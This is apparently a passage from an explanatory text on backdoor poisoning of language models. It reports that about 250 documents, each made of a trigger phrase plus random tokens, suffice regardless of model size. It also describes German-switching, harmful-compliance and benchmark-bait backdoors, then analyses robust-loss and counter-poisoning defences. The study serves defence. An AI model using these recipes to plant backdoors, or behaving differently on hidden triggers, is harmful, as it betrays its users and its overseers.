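Poisoners of pretraining text can write whole documents, but they control only a tiny share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the size of that share matters, using 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest of these had over 20 times as much clean training text as the smallest. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, were trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter. Each dataset included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made up of the opening of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

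The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. It failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough for it to work about equally well on models of every size. The models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned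 examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data.

Attackers can also give people a reason to use poisoned fine-tuning data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built poisoned datasets that raised a model's score on a benchmark while planting a backdoor. When 2% to 10% of the data was poisoned, the backdoors worked on 82% to 100% of test inputs.

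### What this means for guarantees in terms of ε

Most guarantees for robust losses limit the average error in proportion to ε or a power of ε. At ε = 0.0000016, that limit can be tiny. Souly and colleagues' results don't contradict it, because the harm is confined to inputs that contain the trigger.

The moderation example from the previous section suggests why the size of the dataset matters so little. There, five honest messages contained the company's name and resisted the attack. If no honest document contains the trigger, the poison makes up all of the relevant data, however much other text there is. Suppose that the only resistance is a penalty of 25b² on the trigger's coefficient b, and that each of n poisoned examples asks for b = 1. Squared loss gives

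b = n / (n + 50)

so 50 examples are enough for b = 0.5. Huber loss with δ = 0.1 raises the number to 250. The cap makes the attack five times as expensive, but the number of clean examples does not appear in either calculation. Large neural networks are more complicated, and Souly and colleagues suggest that what matters may be the number of separate training steps that include poison.

No published experiment appears to have tested a robust loss against this kind of attack. The result would probably depend on the planted behaviour. No model can predict random tokens, so the gibberish documents keep a high loss even after the model has learned the backdoor, and a trimmed or bounded loss should reduce their influence. German text or a fluent answer to a harmful request is easy to predict once the model has learned the trigger, so its loss should fall and the protection should weaken. Trimming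 the 1% of tokens with the highest loss from the largest model's data would also remove about 6,000 genuine tokens for every poisoned one, many of them from unusual but useful text.

In some other defences for fine-tuning, the defender also poisons the training data. In *P2P* (2025), the defender plants a backdoor that they control and uses it to steer the model's predictions. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) reports that deliberately poisoning 1% of the training data brought the success of the attacker's backdoor close to zero for every type of trigger tested. Smaller shares did not reliably stop the stronger triggers.
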